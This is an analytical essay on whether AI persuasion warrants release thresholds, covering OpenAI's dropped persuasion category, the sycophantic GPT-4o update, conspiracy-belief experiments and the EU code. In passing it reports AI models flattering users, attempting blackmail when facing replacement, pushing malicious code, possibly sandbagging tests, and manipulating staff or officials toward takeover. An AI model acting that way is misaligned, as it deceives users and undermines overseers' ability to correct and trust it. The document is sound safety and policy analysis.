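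OpenAI's own examples of societal solutions are narrower. In 2025 it mentioned its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where images and videos come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI (2026) lists both AI literacy and content provenance in its public policy agenda. Provenance records can help a voter identify a fake video, but they don't protect a saver who knows she is talking to a chatbot and trusts it anyway.

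A problem can also need both a societal response and a release threshold. OpenAI treats biological weapons this way. If a model reached the critical level for biological risk, OpenAI would work towards better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and would also halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### What took its place

OpenAI said it would address persuasion from then on through three measures. The Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, bars the use of its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Its investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, and shut it down.

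These measures have an advantage over a threshold because they apply to every model. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model rated medium, which by its own account would significantly help ordinary scammers. The threshold did nothing to stop them, so OpenAI already relied on usage rules and investigations to deal with all the harm that released models could do. These measures can also be used to stop harmful uses of a skill while allowing good ones. Goldman and Kahn mention that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. A rule that held back persuasive models would also prevent this use.

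The measures depend, however, on OpenAI detecting misuse. An investigator can see what an account asks a model to write, but usually not what happens to the text afterwards. A careful propagandist can have ChatGPT draft innocent-looking messages and then post them elsewhere under many names. The rules on political campaigning also don't cover investment fraud, which is left to OpenAI's other policies and its misuse team. None of the three measures requires OpenAI to delay a model, however persuasive it becomes.

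### The critics and the replies to them

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in areas such as politics, where AI's persuasive power was "still a contested issue". A defender of OpenAI could argue that this uncertainty makes a ban on using models for campaigning safer than a threshold, because the ban applies however persuasive the models turn out to be. But the ban still has to work in practice, and outsiders can't easily check that it does.

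Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be very dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or citizens of authoritarian states. Her criticism is fair, but the old category would not have helped much because it gave each model one rating for everybody. Usage rules can at least set different limits for a thirteen-year-old and an adult.

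Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned of a trend in which companies play down risks just as their models come closer to posing them. OpenAI could answer that it had rated deep research medium for persuasion, so it was not removing the threshold to release a model rated high. But its models already beat most human arguments in its own test, and once it stopped publishing persuasion ratings, outsiders could no longer easily tell whether the next model was closer to high.

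The most detailed criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had considered the persuasion category one of the best things about the 2023 framework. He accepts that society must deal with a lot of ordinary persuasion, and that harms people can fix after they start may not belong in a framework for catastrophes. But he objects that very strong persuasion might prevent people from fixing the harm. People influenced by such a model would not want to stop it, and it could even convince its assessors that its persuasive ability was nothing special. He thinks this problem starts well below the old critical level, and that a company has to track an ability long before it becomes dangerous.

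The best reply is that OpenAI still deals with much of this under other names. One of its research categories covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example through deception, and another covers models that can carry out long plans without human direction, including any social engineering the plan requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, takes a similar view. It is scathing about OpenAI's general safety record but says that dropping persuasion "seems right", and it expresses some concern about manipulation and deception but much less about models changing people's opinions.

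Under the 2025 framework, however, those two research categories lead to extra safeguards only if the model has also reached high or critical in a tracked category such as hacking. A model that was extraordinary at persuading people but mediocre at everything else would not trigger them. Such a model may be unlikely, since general ability and persuasion tend to improve together, but it is the one Mowshowitz is worried about. He also asked why persuasion did not at least become a research category. OpenAI says it continues to study how persuasive its models are and how people relate to them, but it has not said why that work should be outside the framework, where its Safety Advisory Group has no duty to review the results.

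### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, ten days after OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had combined several changes that each looked useful. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which tend to favor agreement. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks included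 no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The old persuasion category would probably not have caught this. Its tests measured how well a model could argue or trick people, but the problem here was that the updated model agreed too readily. Usage rules could not have caught it either, because the users had done nothing wrong. The Model Spec at the time already included a rule against sycophancy, but such a rule has little effect unless someone checks whether the model follows it.

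OpenAI then promised a new kind of release check, which would treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. Rough indicators or testers' impressions could be enough to block it when precise measurement wasn't possible, even if users in a trial liked the model. The new check concerns how a model tends to behave, whereas the threshold OpenAI had removed concerned what a model can do. OpenAI set no level at which it must stop a launch, so the promise leaves more to judgement than the 2023 rule did.

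The promise also seems inconsistent with the removal. If OpenAI dropped persuasion in April partly because it lacked good tests, it is hard to see why testers' impressions were good enough to stop a flattering model in May. OpenAI could have kept persuasion under the same kind of loose check.

The withdrawal partly supports OpenAI's case. The company ran the model on its own computers and could replace it within days, which is how a policy of releasing and monitoring is supposed to work. But this flattery was so blatant that users complained publicly, and a subtler update might have stayed in place for months.

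In October 2025, after removing its persuasion threshold, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for future models would cover a related risk, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These tests measure whether a model's replies encourage such attachment, but not how many users become dependent.

### Harmful manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its rules through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, together with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework's threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident,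 is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory", the word Google uses, but Google's exploratory level has a definition, a test and consequences. OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or how severe the harm from manipulation would be. It says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but without a tier or an estimate, it is unclear how manipulation could ever lead OpenAI to conclude that a model exceeds that level.

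OpenAI removed the threshold because it believes many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through tests of the model before release. This argument is convincing for influence operations, because they consist of accounts, audiences and repeated messages, which don't exist until someone starts the operation.

Monitoring still depends on testing, because a developer decides how closely to watch a model partly by judging what it can do. In a 2026 incident unrelated to persuasion, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made a new monitoring system compulsory for training its most capable models. The system checks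 every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. A slow campaign of persuasion would probably be harder to spot than a break-in, since each message might look harmless by itself.

That incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to announce in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discusses both, but neither gave the company a new reason to bring back its persuasion threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes alignment tests when staff first use a model inside the company, followed by protection against misuse and misbehavior once the model is public. Alignment tests are suited to finding a model that manipulates people for its own ends,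 but poorly suited to finding one that does so only when a customer asks. OpenAI still relies on detecting customers who misuse its models this way.

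## The case that persuasion does not justify delay

OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold but still regards persuasion as a risk that somebody has to manage. A more sceptical view is that persuasion is not a good reason to hold a model back, because the risk is too small and the benefits of persuasive models are too large.

### Why skill at persuading may not be enough

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part of influence. Suppose a campaign has a model that argues very well for a tax cut. That skill won't get a voter to open the message, and the voter must then keep reading, trust the sender and stay convinced after hearing from the other side. Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people are generally sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount information from sources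 they distrust. They will probably treat chatbots the same way.

The cost of reaching people also limits how cheap persuasion can become. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts the total for persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but persuasion still costs far more than the production of content alone, which OpenAI's 2023 threshold largely relied on being almost free.

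All this applies mainly to strangers who want an audience. A chatbot that someone consults every day already has her attention and probably some of her trust, but the subject on which it could persuade her may rarely come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. It moved them about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. The result is less reassuring about bad financial advice, because a saver who asks her chatbot about her pension has raised the subject herself.

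### What a delay would cost

Persuasive skill would help a model talk a saver out of a bad investment as well as into one. Simon mentions studies in which chatbots made people less worried about HPV vaccination and more favorable to climate action, and suggests that public bodies could use chatbots to help people quit smoking. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Teaching also depends on persuasion, since a pupil who believes that heavy objects always fall faster needs an explanation convincing enough to change her mind.

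A persuasion threshold that delays a model's release also delays all its other uses. If a developer delayed a model for six months because of its persuasion score, programmers and doctors who had no intention of using it to persuade anyone would also have to wait six months.

### The conspiracy-belief experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that persuasive models can do good. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI model restated the belief as a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their reasons with evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the statement again.

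Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed fell by about 20% on average. At that rate, someone who began 80% sure of a theory would end up about 64% sure and would still believe it. The effect was still there two months later. It also occurred among people with entrenched beliefs, and participants became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

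*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, from September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

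In *Just the Facts*, the original researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American believers to find out why the conversations work. In the first, a conversation with GPT-4 cut average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. It worked about as well when the researchers presented it as a debate, halved the length of the model's replies or warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences, so a friendly tone may still help a little.

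The second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Relative to starting belief, the reductions were about 14% in the first experiment and 18% in the second, somewhat smaller than in 2024.

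The same three researchers have also extended the method with other colleagues. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a 2025 experiment with 955 people, the method also worked on participants who thought they were talking to a human. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in such theories among 1,224 Americans who held them. Participants who started with an unfavorable view of Jews also came to see them more favorably.

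These experiments support Simon's picture of persuasion as an exchange of reasons. They are weaker evidence that delay does harm, because a 2024 model already provided the benefit. GPT-5.2 produced a larger drop than GPT-4, but the two experiments recruited and screened people differently, so the difference may not be due to the newer model. If a developer held back its next model, people could still use current ones to check a conspiracy theory. They would probably lose more from not having the new model's other abilities.

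### Deciding what adults may hear

A new model might explain the case for a wealth tax so well that many people come to support one. If every claim is true and people are free to check the argument and reject it, it is hard to say what harm the model has done, but an efficacy test would still record a large effect. A developer that held the model back because of that effect would be treating people's agreement as evidence of faulty thinking, and deciding for other adults that some arguments are too convincing for them to hear.

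In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford compares models with books, which also persuade people through facts and arguments. For thousands of years, anyone has been able to fill a book with lies. He thinks societies cope because people argue with each other, check facts and stop trusting unreliable sources. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Every reader of a book sees the same text, so critics can find its errors and answer them in public, but they can't see what a chatbot tells a user in private.

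This argument also has a legal version. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz is inclined to think that restrictions on AI speech violate the free-speech rights of users or developers under the American constitution, with exceptions for extreme danger. That is an argument against some laws, but a company that keeps its own model in-house is not censoring anyone in the legal sense, and its freedom of expression includes the freedom not to publish. Mowshowitz also criticised OpenAI for dropping its persuasion threshold, so someone can value free speech highly and still want developers to have such a threshold.

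Respect for people's autonomy is also the main reason to object to manipulation. A saver can't exercise her judgement properly if a model has made up its evidence, or if she doesn't know that someone has instructed it to sell her a fund. Disclosure would help with the second problem. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them and by 10.9 points in the standard version, with no detectable difference between the two. Developers could therefore make models declare their purpose without losing much honest persuasion. But the same result suggests that a warning alone may not protect people very well.

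### Earlier alarms about elections

Sceptics can also point out that people have worried about persuasive technology before. After 2016, many believed that the data company Cambridge Analytica had helped decide the American presidential election and the British referendum on EU membership by using personal data to target voters. Simon says later research has largely debunked such claims about targeted messages.

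American campaigns hardly used AI for advertising in the 2024 elections, despite similar fears beforehand. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending in the 2026 cycle was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which puts 2024 spending at roughly $60,000. Foreign propagandists did use AI in 2024, but without much success. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Many such operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

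This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will swing the next election. It is weaker evidence of what a skilled and well-funded campaign could do, because the advertisers made little effort, spending just $60,000, and OpenAI could rate only the operations it caught.

False alarms can also do damage. Simon is more worried about trust in institutions than about persuasion, and warns that democracy could suffer if people believe AI is corrupting elections when it isn't. A developer might well encourage that belief by announcing that it had built a model too persuasive to release.

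### Useful persuasion does not need deceit

A critic can accept that persuasive models do good and still want a threshold, because safeguards against lying should preserve most of that good. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker in the 2024 conspiracy experiments rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true and none false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue for or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o, which had permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. These similar effects count against Stafford's hope that the truth has an advantage, at least in a single conversation. When they told the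 model to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.

Sceptics can reply that this is an argument for honest models, and that developers can train a model to be honest without delaying it. They can add that the damage was reversible. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. (This correction came straight away, which a fraudster would not arrange.)

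The reply would be more convincing if developers reliably trained their models this way. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief in them fell even when the researchers told the model to increase it. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and when they did, 41% to 89% of their claims were false. A release threshold would at least give developers a deadline for fixing this. Honesty training also has limits. Even when GPT-4o kept to accurate claims, it misled some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

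### Vulnerable people behind a small average

An average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot moves a thousand people by one point each, there is little to worry about. If it moves ten of them by 100 points and the rest not at all, the average is the same, but those ten may be in serious trouble.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues examined whether some people were easier to sway than others across all four of their experiments. They estimated how much a person's final belief would differ depending on whether the model argued for or against the theory. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to sway, while frequent users of AI were harder to sway. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

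For a sceptic, this is fairly reassuring. The most movable quarter shifted about twice as far as the least movable, a real difference but much smaller than in the example of the ten people. If some groups do need more protection, a developer can set age limits or add extra safeguards for users in distress, and still release the model to everyone else.

However, the participants were adult volunteers in an online study, so the results are weak evidence about children or people in a mental health crisis. Comparing quarters of a sample also can't rule out an extreme effect on one person in a thousand. Targeted protection requires the developer to recognise who is vulnerable, which is difficult from text alone. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against delaying a model for everyone than against testing it on these groups before release.

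### Past elections involved weaker models

The models of 2024 were much less capable than today's. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is now more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, so AI's apparently limited effect on the 2024 elections may be a poor guide to its effect on future ones.

Tadepalli answers that the 2026 midterms were quiet as well. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If AI messages had won over many voters late in the campaign, we would expect the polls to have underestimated the Republicans instead. Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters, but one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Even Linch, who is much more worried about persuasion than Simon is, thinks that current models probably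 don't outdo professionals outside the lab (*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, 2026).

The polling argument is weak by itself because many things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is very different from a long conversation. The 1.7% figure is stronger evidence because it fits Simon's claim that attention is the scarce resource. A better debater would have had the same trouble getting voters to reply.

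For now, this is a reasonable answer to fears about election campaigns. It doesn't cover situations where a model already has someone's full attention, such as when employees at the company building it read its output as part of their job.

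## The case that persuasion could weaken human control

An employee who helps decide whether a new model is safe may already have worked with it for weeks. If the model had aims of its own, it would have had time to win her trust. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, set out the wider argument in December 2026. If the argument is right, developers need thresholds that take effect earlier than Google's.

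### From today's models to a takeover

Linch's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems now persuade within the human range. Linch puts them between professionals and the very best humans in laboratory conversations, and between ordinary people and professionals in the real world.
2. They could become much better than the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.
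4. Very strong persuasion could be catastrophic even without a takeover.
5. People should therefore do far more to reduce and counteract it.

The premise about today's models has the best support, and the other premises are forecasts. Linch gives a lower estimate for the real world partly because industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office work, while software engineers have adopted them very quickly.

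Linch uses "superhuman" to mean something like substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The argument doesn't require a sequence of words that could hijack anyone's mind.

New evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research appeared after Linch had written most of the article, and Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated research. If automated research comes first, persuasion may not be part of the earliest danger.

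Zvi Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's removal of its persuasion threshold on the basis of a similar forecast. He thinks OpenAI had mundane, reversible harms in mind, and that a stronger model could persuade people not to reverse the damage. He also rejects defending only against dangers that a developer can describe in detail, since a very capable model may find others. This second worry is reasonable, but it would justify a threshold for almost any ability, so it can't show that persuasion in particular needs one.

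### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Models may soon have little left to gain in persuasion if it has a low ceiling, as noughts and crosses does. No computer can beat a careful child at that game, because perfect play always leads to a draw. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued on an Electronic Frontier Foundation podcast that no "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He expects AI to do most tasks little or no better than human professionals, partly because many of those tasks have a performance ceiling.

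There are other reasons to expect a limit on how persuasive models can become. Chance affects political outcomes, and a famous politician's success may owe more to timing than to talent. A commenter on the online essay *slightly super persuasion will do* adds that evolution probably shaped people to be good at persuasion much more than at mathematics, so models may take longer to overtake people at persuasion.

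*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes how AI could become extremely persuasive without any specially powerful wording. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really benefits both her and the persuader, and show her the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and arranged swaps that gave senators the seats they wanted. This gave him immense power, although many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find many more such deals.

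Narayanan may well be right about a ceiling for single messages, but Binder gives a good reason to doubt that it applies to bargaining over months. A model's scores could therefore level off in tests of short conversations while it kept getting better at making deals. However, Johnson held an office that let him arrange the swaps, and an AI would need a similar position.

### Why staff and officials might come first

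To gain more freedom, a model would at first depend on people, who decide what it may access and how closely to monitor it. The developer's employees are the first to use it. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a developer should address the risk of a model manipulating its staff before using that model internally. They warn that manipulation by a misaligned model, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users, may look just like helpful advice and may build up over many conversations.

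Tadepalli is sceptical about political persuasion by AI, but his reasons apply less to a developer's staff. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers agree to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Employees also have to pay attention to a model they work with, and they will probably trust it more as it proves useful. But a safety researcher whose job is to doubt the model is likely to have firmer views than a volunteer discussing an unfamiliar policy.

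The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies the argument to government. In its example, a politician once ignored her AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells her, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is undermining her. She has little reason to distinguish this claim from the AI's surprising but true advice, and most of the supporting evidence comes from the same AI. According to the post, politicians will have strong incentives to trust such a useful adviser, because those who don't will work more slowly and lose out to those who do.

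The post deliberately assumes that nobody has taken precautions and that different AI systems help one another. A politician could ask a rival company's model to check the claim. The post argues that the rival model might be unwilling or unable to expose the lie, and that the politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. This is possible, but checking with a second model takes little effort, so an official could do it routinely for important decisions.

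According to *slightly super persuasion will do*, the leaders of AI companies would be the most obvious people for a model to influence, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to favor things they helped create. The essay also reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back. This objection is strong against a plan that requires persuading millions of people, but weaker if persuading a few executives is enough. One reader asked what a persuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running, and another answered that it would convince everyone it was safe and speed up the building of robots.

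A model must also be inclined to do this. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, and the scenarios were artificial, but the result makes it harder to assume that models will never act against their overseers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that a model tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test.

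Experts disagree about how serious these risks are. In *Persuasion Undermining Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked selected researchers about several scenarios and got very mixed answers about which were riskiest. Much of the disagreement came from different views of how effective AI persuasion is.

### Damage without a takeover

Linch thinks superhuman persuasion could also lead people to believe false things just when they need good judgement to manage the arrival of superhuman AI. It could also make people settle on preferences they would have rejected after more careful thought. Neither harm requires a model with its own aims. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that companies have a financial reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but not necessarily to avoid persuasion or falsehoods that users won't notice.

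Binder's deals could be dangerous even if every statement behind them were true. Suppose an AI finds a shopkeeper a cheaper supplier and gains some influence in return. She might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but if she refuses, she loses the whole benefit and hardly slows the AI down, because everyone else still accepts such deals. A test for harmful manipulation would not detect a problem, since the AI gave her accurate reasons and left her free to decide.

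Competition between AI systems could limit this by forcing each to offer better terms. Binder isn't confident that it would, because the smartest system could use its early gains to find still better deals. A sceptic could also say that this is a problem of concentrated economic power, which competition law might handle better than a persuasion threshold.

### Experts with time to check, and warnings

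Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over expert humans came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI limited to human response speed and message length.

This is encouraging for a developer's safety team. According to Linch, the persuaders in those experiments had 8 to 15 minutes to change an ordinary person's mind. A safety reviewer may have days, can ask colleagues, and can run the model's code to check that it works as described. With more time, a long list of claims gives her more chances to catch an error. A developer could also require short written arguments for any change to a safeguard, which would remove some of the AI's advantage with little downside.

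But the experiments didn't test experts who had time to check, so the advantage may persist. A reviewer can't check everything herself, and a check by another copy of the same model isn't independent. She can also confirm every claim in a report and still reach the wrong conclusion because the model left something out.

Warnings are unlikely to be enough. They made no detectable difference in the conspiracy-belief experiments, although participants there mostly heard sound evidence and so had little reason to resist. Employees who know that a model might deceive them could be more careful, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests the effect may be small, because people keep trusting a system they know to be fallible if it is right often enough. Requiring someone to check certain decisions without the model's help would probably protect employees better.

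### How the thresholds would differ

A threshold designed to protect human control would differ in several ways from one written for misuse, such as Google's.

| | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | A customer or a thief | The model |
| Who is at risk first | Members of the public | The developer's staff, then perhaps officials |
| When the developer needs to test | Before outside release | Before internal use, and again during training |
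| What it needs to measure | Ability to persuade | Ability and inclination |
| What a hold would cover | Outside release | Internal use, and possibly further training |

Common safeguards against misuse also don't fit this problem well. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so it doesn't address a model that persuades people without being asked. It is also weak when users do make harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control.

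Dassanayake and colleagues propose a safety case for using a model internally. The developer would have to show that its model can't successfully manipulate staff, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. They think models in 2025 were probably too weak for advanced manipulation, so showing inability could be enough. They also think realistic tests need human participants.

Their example of a standard is much more precise than Google's wording. It requires 99% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each test task. This would be expensive to meet. If the attempts are independent, a developer needs about 4,600 of them on every task without a single success, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 1% chance of failing that many times in a row. Few available participants resemble the developer's own safety staff, and a model that recognised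 the test could underperform on purpose.

Pausing training makes sense if further training could make a model persuasive enough to mislead the people assessing it. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have stopped development of a model that remained at the critical level for persuasion. Mowshowitz argues that developers need to pause development before a model reaches a critical level, because by then it may be too late.

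Developers sometimes delay training. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The stated reason was to improve security and alignment, not to address persuasion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026) that Anthropic delayed on its own initiative.

Sceptics can reply that developers already look for models with harmful aims. Google has separate rules for models that might evade oversight, and OpenAI runs alignment tests when staff first use a model. If those tests were reliable, a model's persuasive ability would matter much less, at least to the risk of a takeover. But people still have to interpret the results, and may rely on the model's own explanations when they do. Simon would add that people can inspect and reject the reasons an AI gives them.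 That is a good argument when a reviewer has time and independent evidence, but it is weak when a busy official gets all their information from one system.

When testing a new model before internal use, a developer also has to consider that a long delay would keep the model from safety researchers who could use it to find faults in other systems. The developer could reduce this problem by giving a small, closely monitored group early access and keeping everyone else away from the model until the tests are complete.

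### Findings that would change the argument

A trial with experienced engineers would be more informative than another study of strangers' political views. The engineers could work with a model on harmless mock projects for several weeks, knowing that it might mislead them and with ample time to check its advice. The case for testing models before internal use would be much stronger if the engineers still approved many more unsafe changes than a group working without the model, and weaker if the difference disappeared once they had a day to check.

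Researchers could look for the ceiling by testing successive models in long negotiations as well as short conversations. Linch's forecast would gain support if models kept improving beyond the best human negotiators, and several generations without improvement would count against it. Researchers could also test whether a model from a rival developer reliably exposes a misleading adviser, and whether officials act on what it tells them. If both happened, much of the danger in the politician's story would be removed, but the danger from Binder's honest deals would remain because they involve no lie to expose.

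## What the EU code and other developers' frameworks require

Google and OpenAI each decided for themselves whether persuasion deserved a release threshold, but in the European Union that decision is no longer entirely theirs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers that come with the strongest abilities. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, whatever its own policy covers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

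### What the code counts as harmful manipulation

The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. This distortion can target whole populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Samwald and colleagues single out long exchanges, and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

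The code is wider than Google's manipulation level. Google requires a change in both beliefs and behavior, while the code requires a change in either. The code could also cover mass-produced propaganda articles, which Google's focus on conversations probably leaves out. And because the code mentions decision-makers, a model that misled a single finance minister would count even if no ordinary voter ever spoke to it. This brings the code closer to addressing the worries about officials and human control.

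The definition depends heavily on the word "distortion", however. Honest, convincing arguments can also change beliefs on a large scale, but most people would hesitate to call that distortion. The code's glossary defines deception but not distortion or manipulation, so signatories have to decide for themselves what counts as distortion.

OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion in 2025 are weak grounds for excluding it under the code. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is immediate or irreparable, among other conditions. Samwald and colleagues treat speed and irreversibility as features that contribute to a systemic risk, but a risk can qualify without them. A signatory also cannot use immature science as a reason to leave out manipulation, because the code invokes the precautionary principle when data are too poor for a complete assessment.

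### From assessment to a release decision

A signatory starts by writing scenarios, such as a fraud ring using the model to talk to a million savers. It then gathers evidence from other sources, such as past incidents or interviews with vulnerable people, before testing the model itself. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities nobody had thought to look for. The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be rough, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, so a developer can't skip it for lack of precise figures.

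The signatory must also define risk tiers, which serve the same purpose as Google's critical capability levels. Tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The code allows other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit, but not for the four named risks, of which manipulation is probably the least suited to tiers.

For each tier, the developer says in advance what safeguards it would need. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, because its tests may underestimate the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards.

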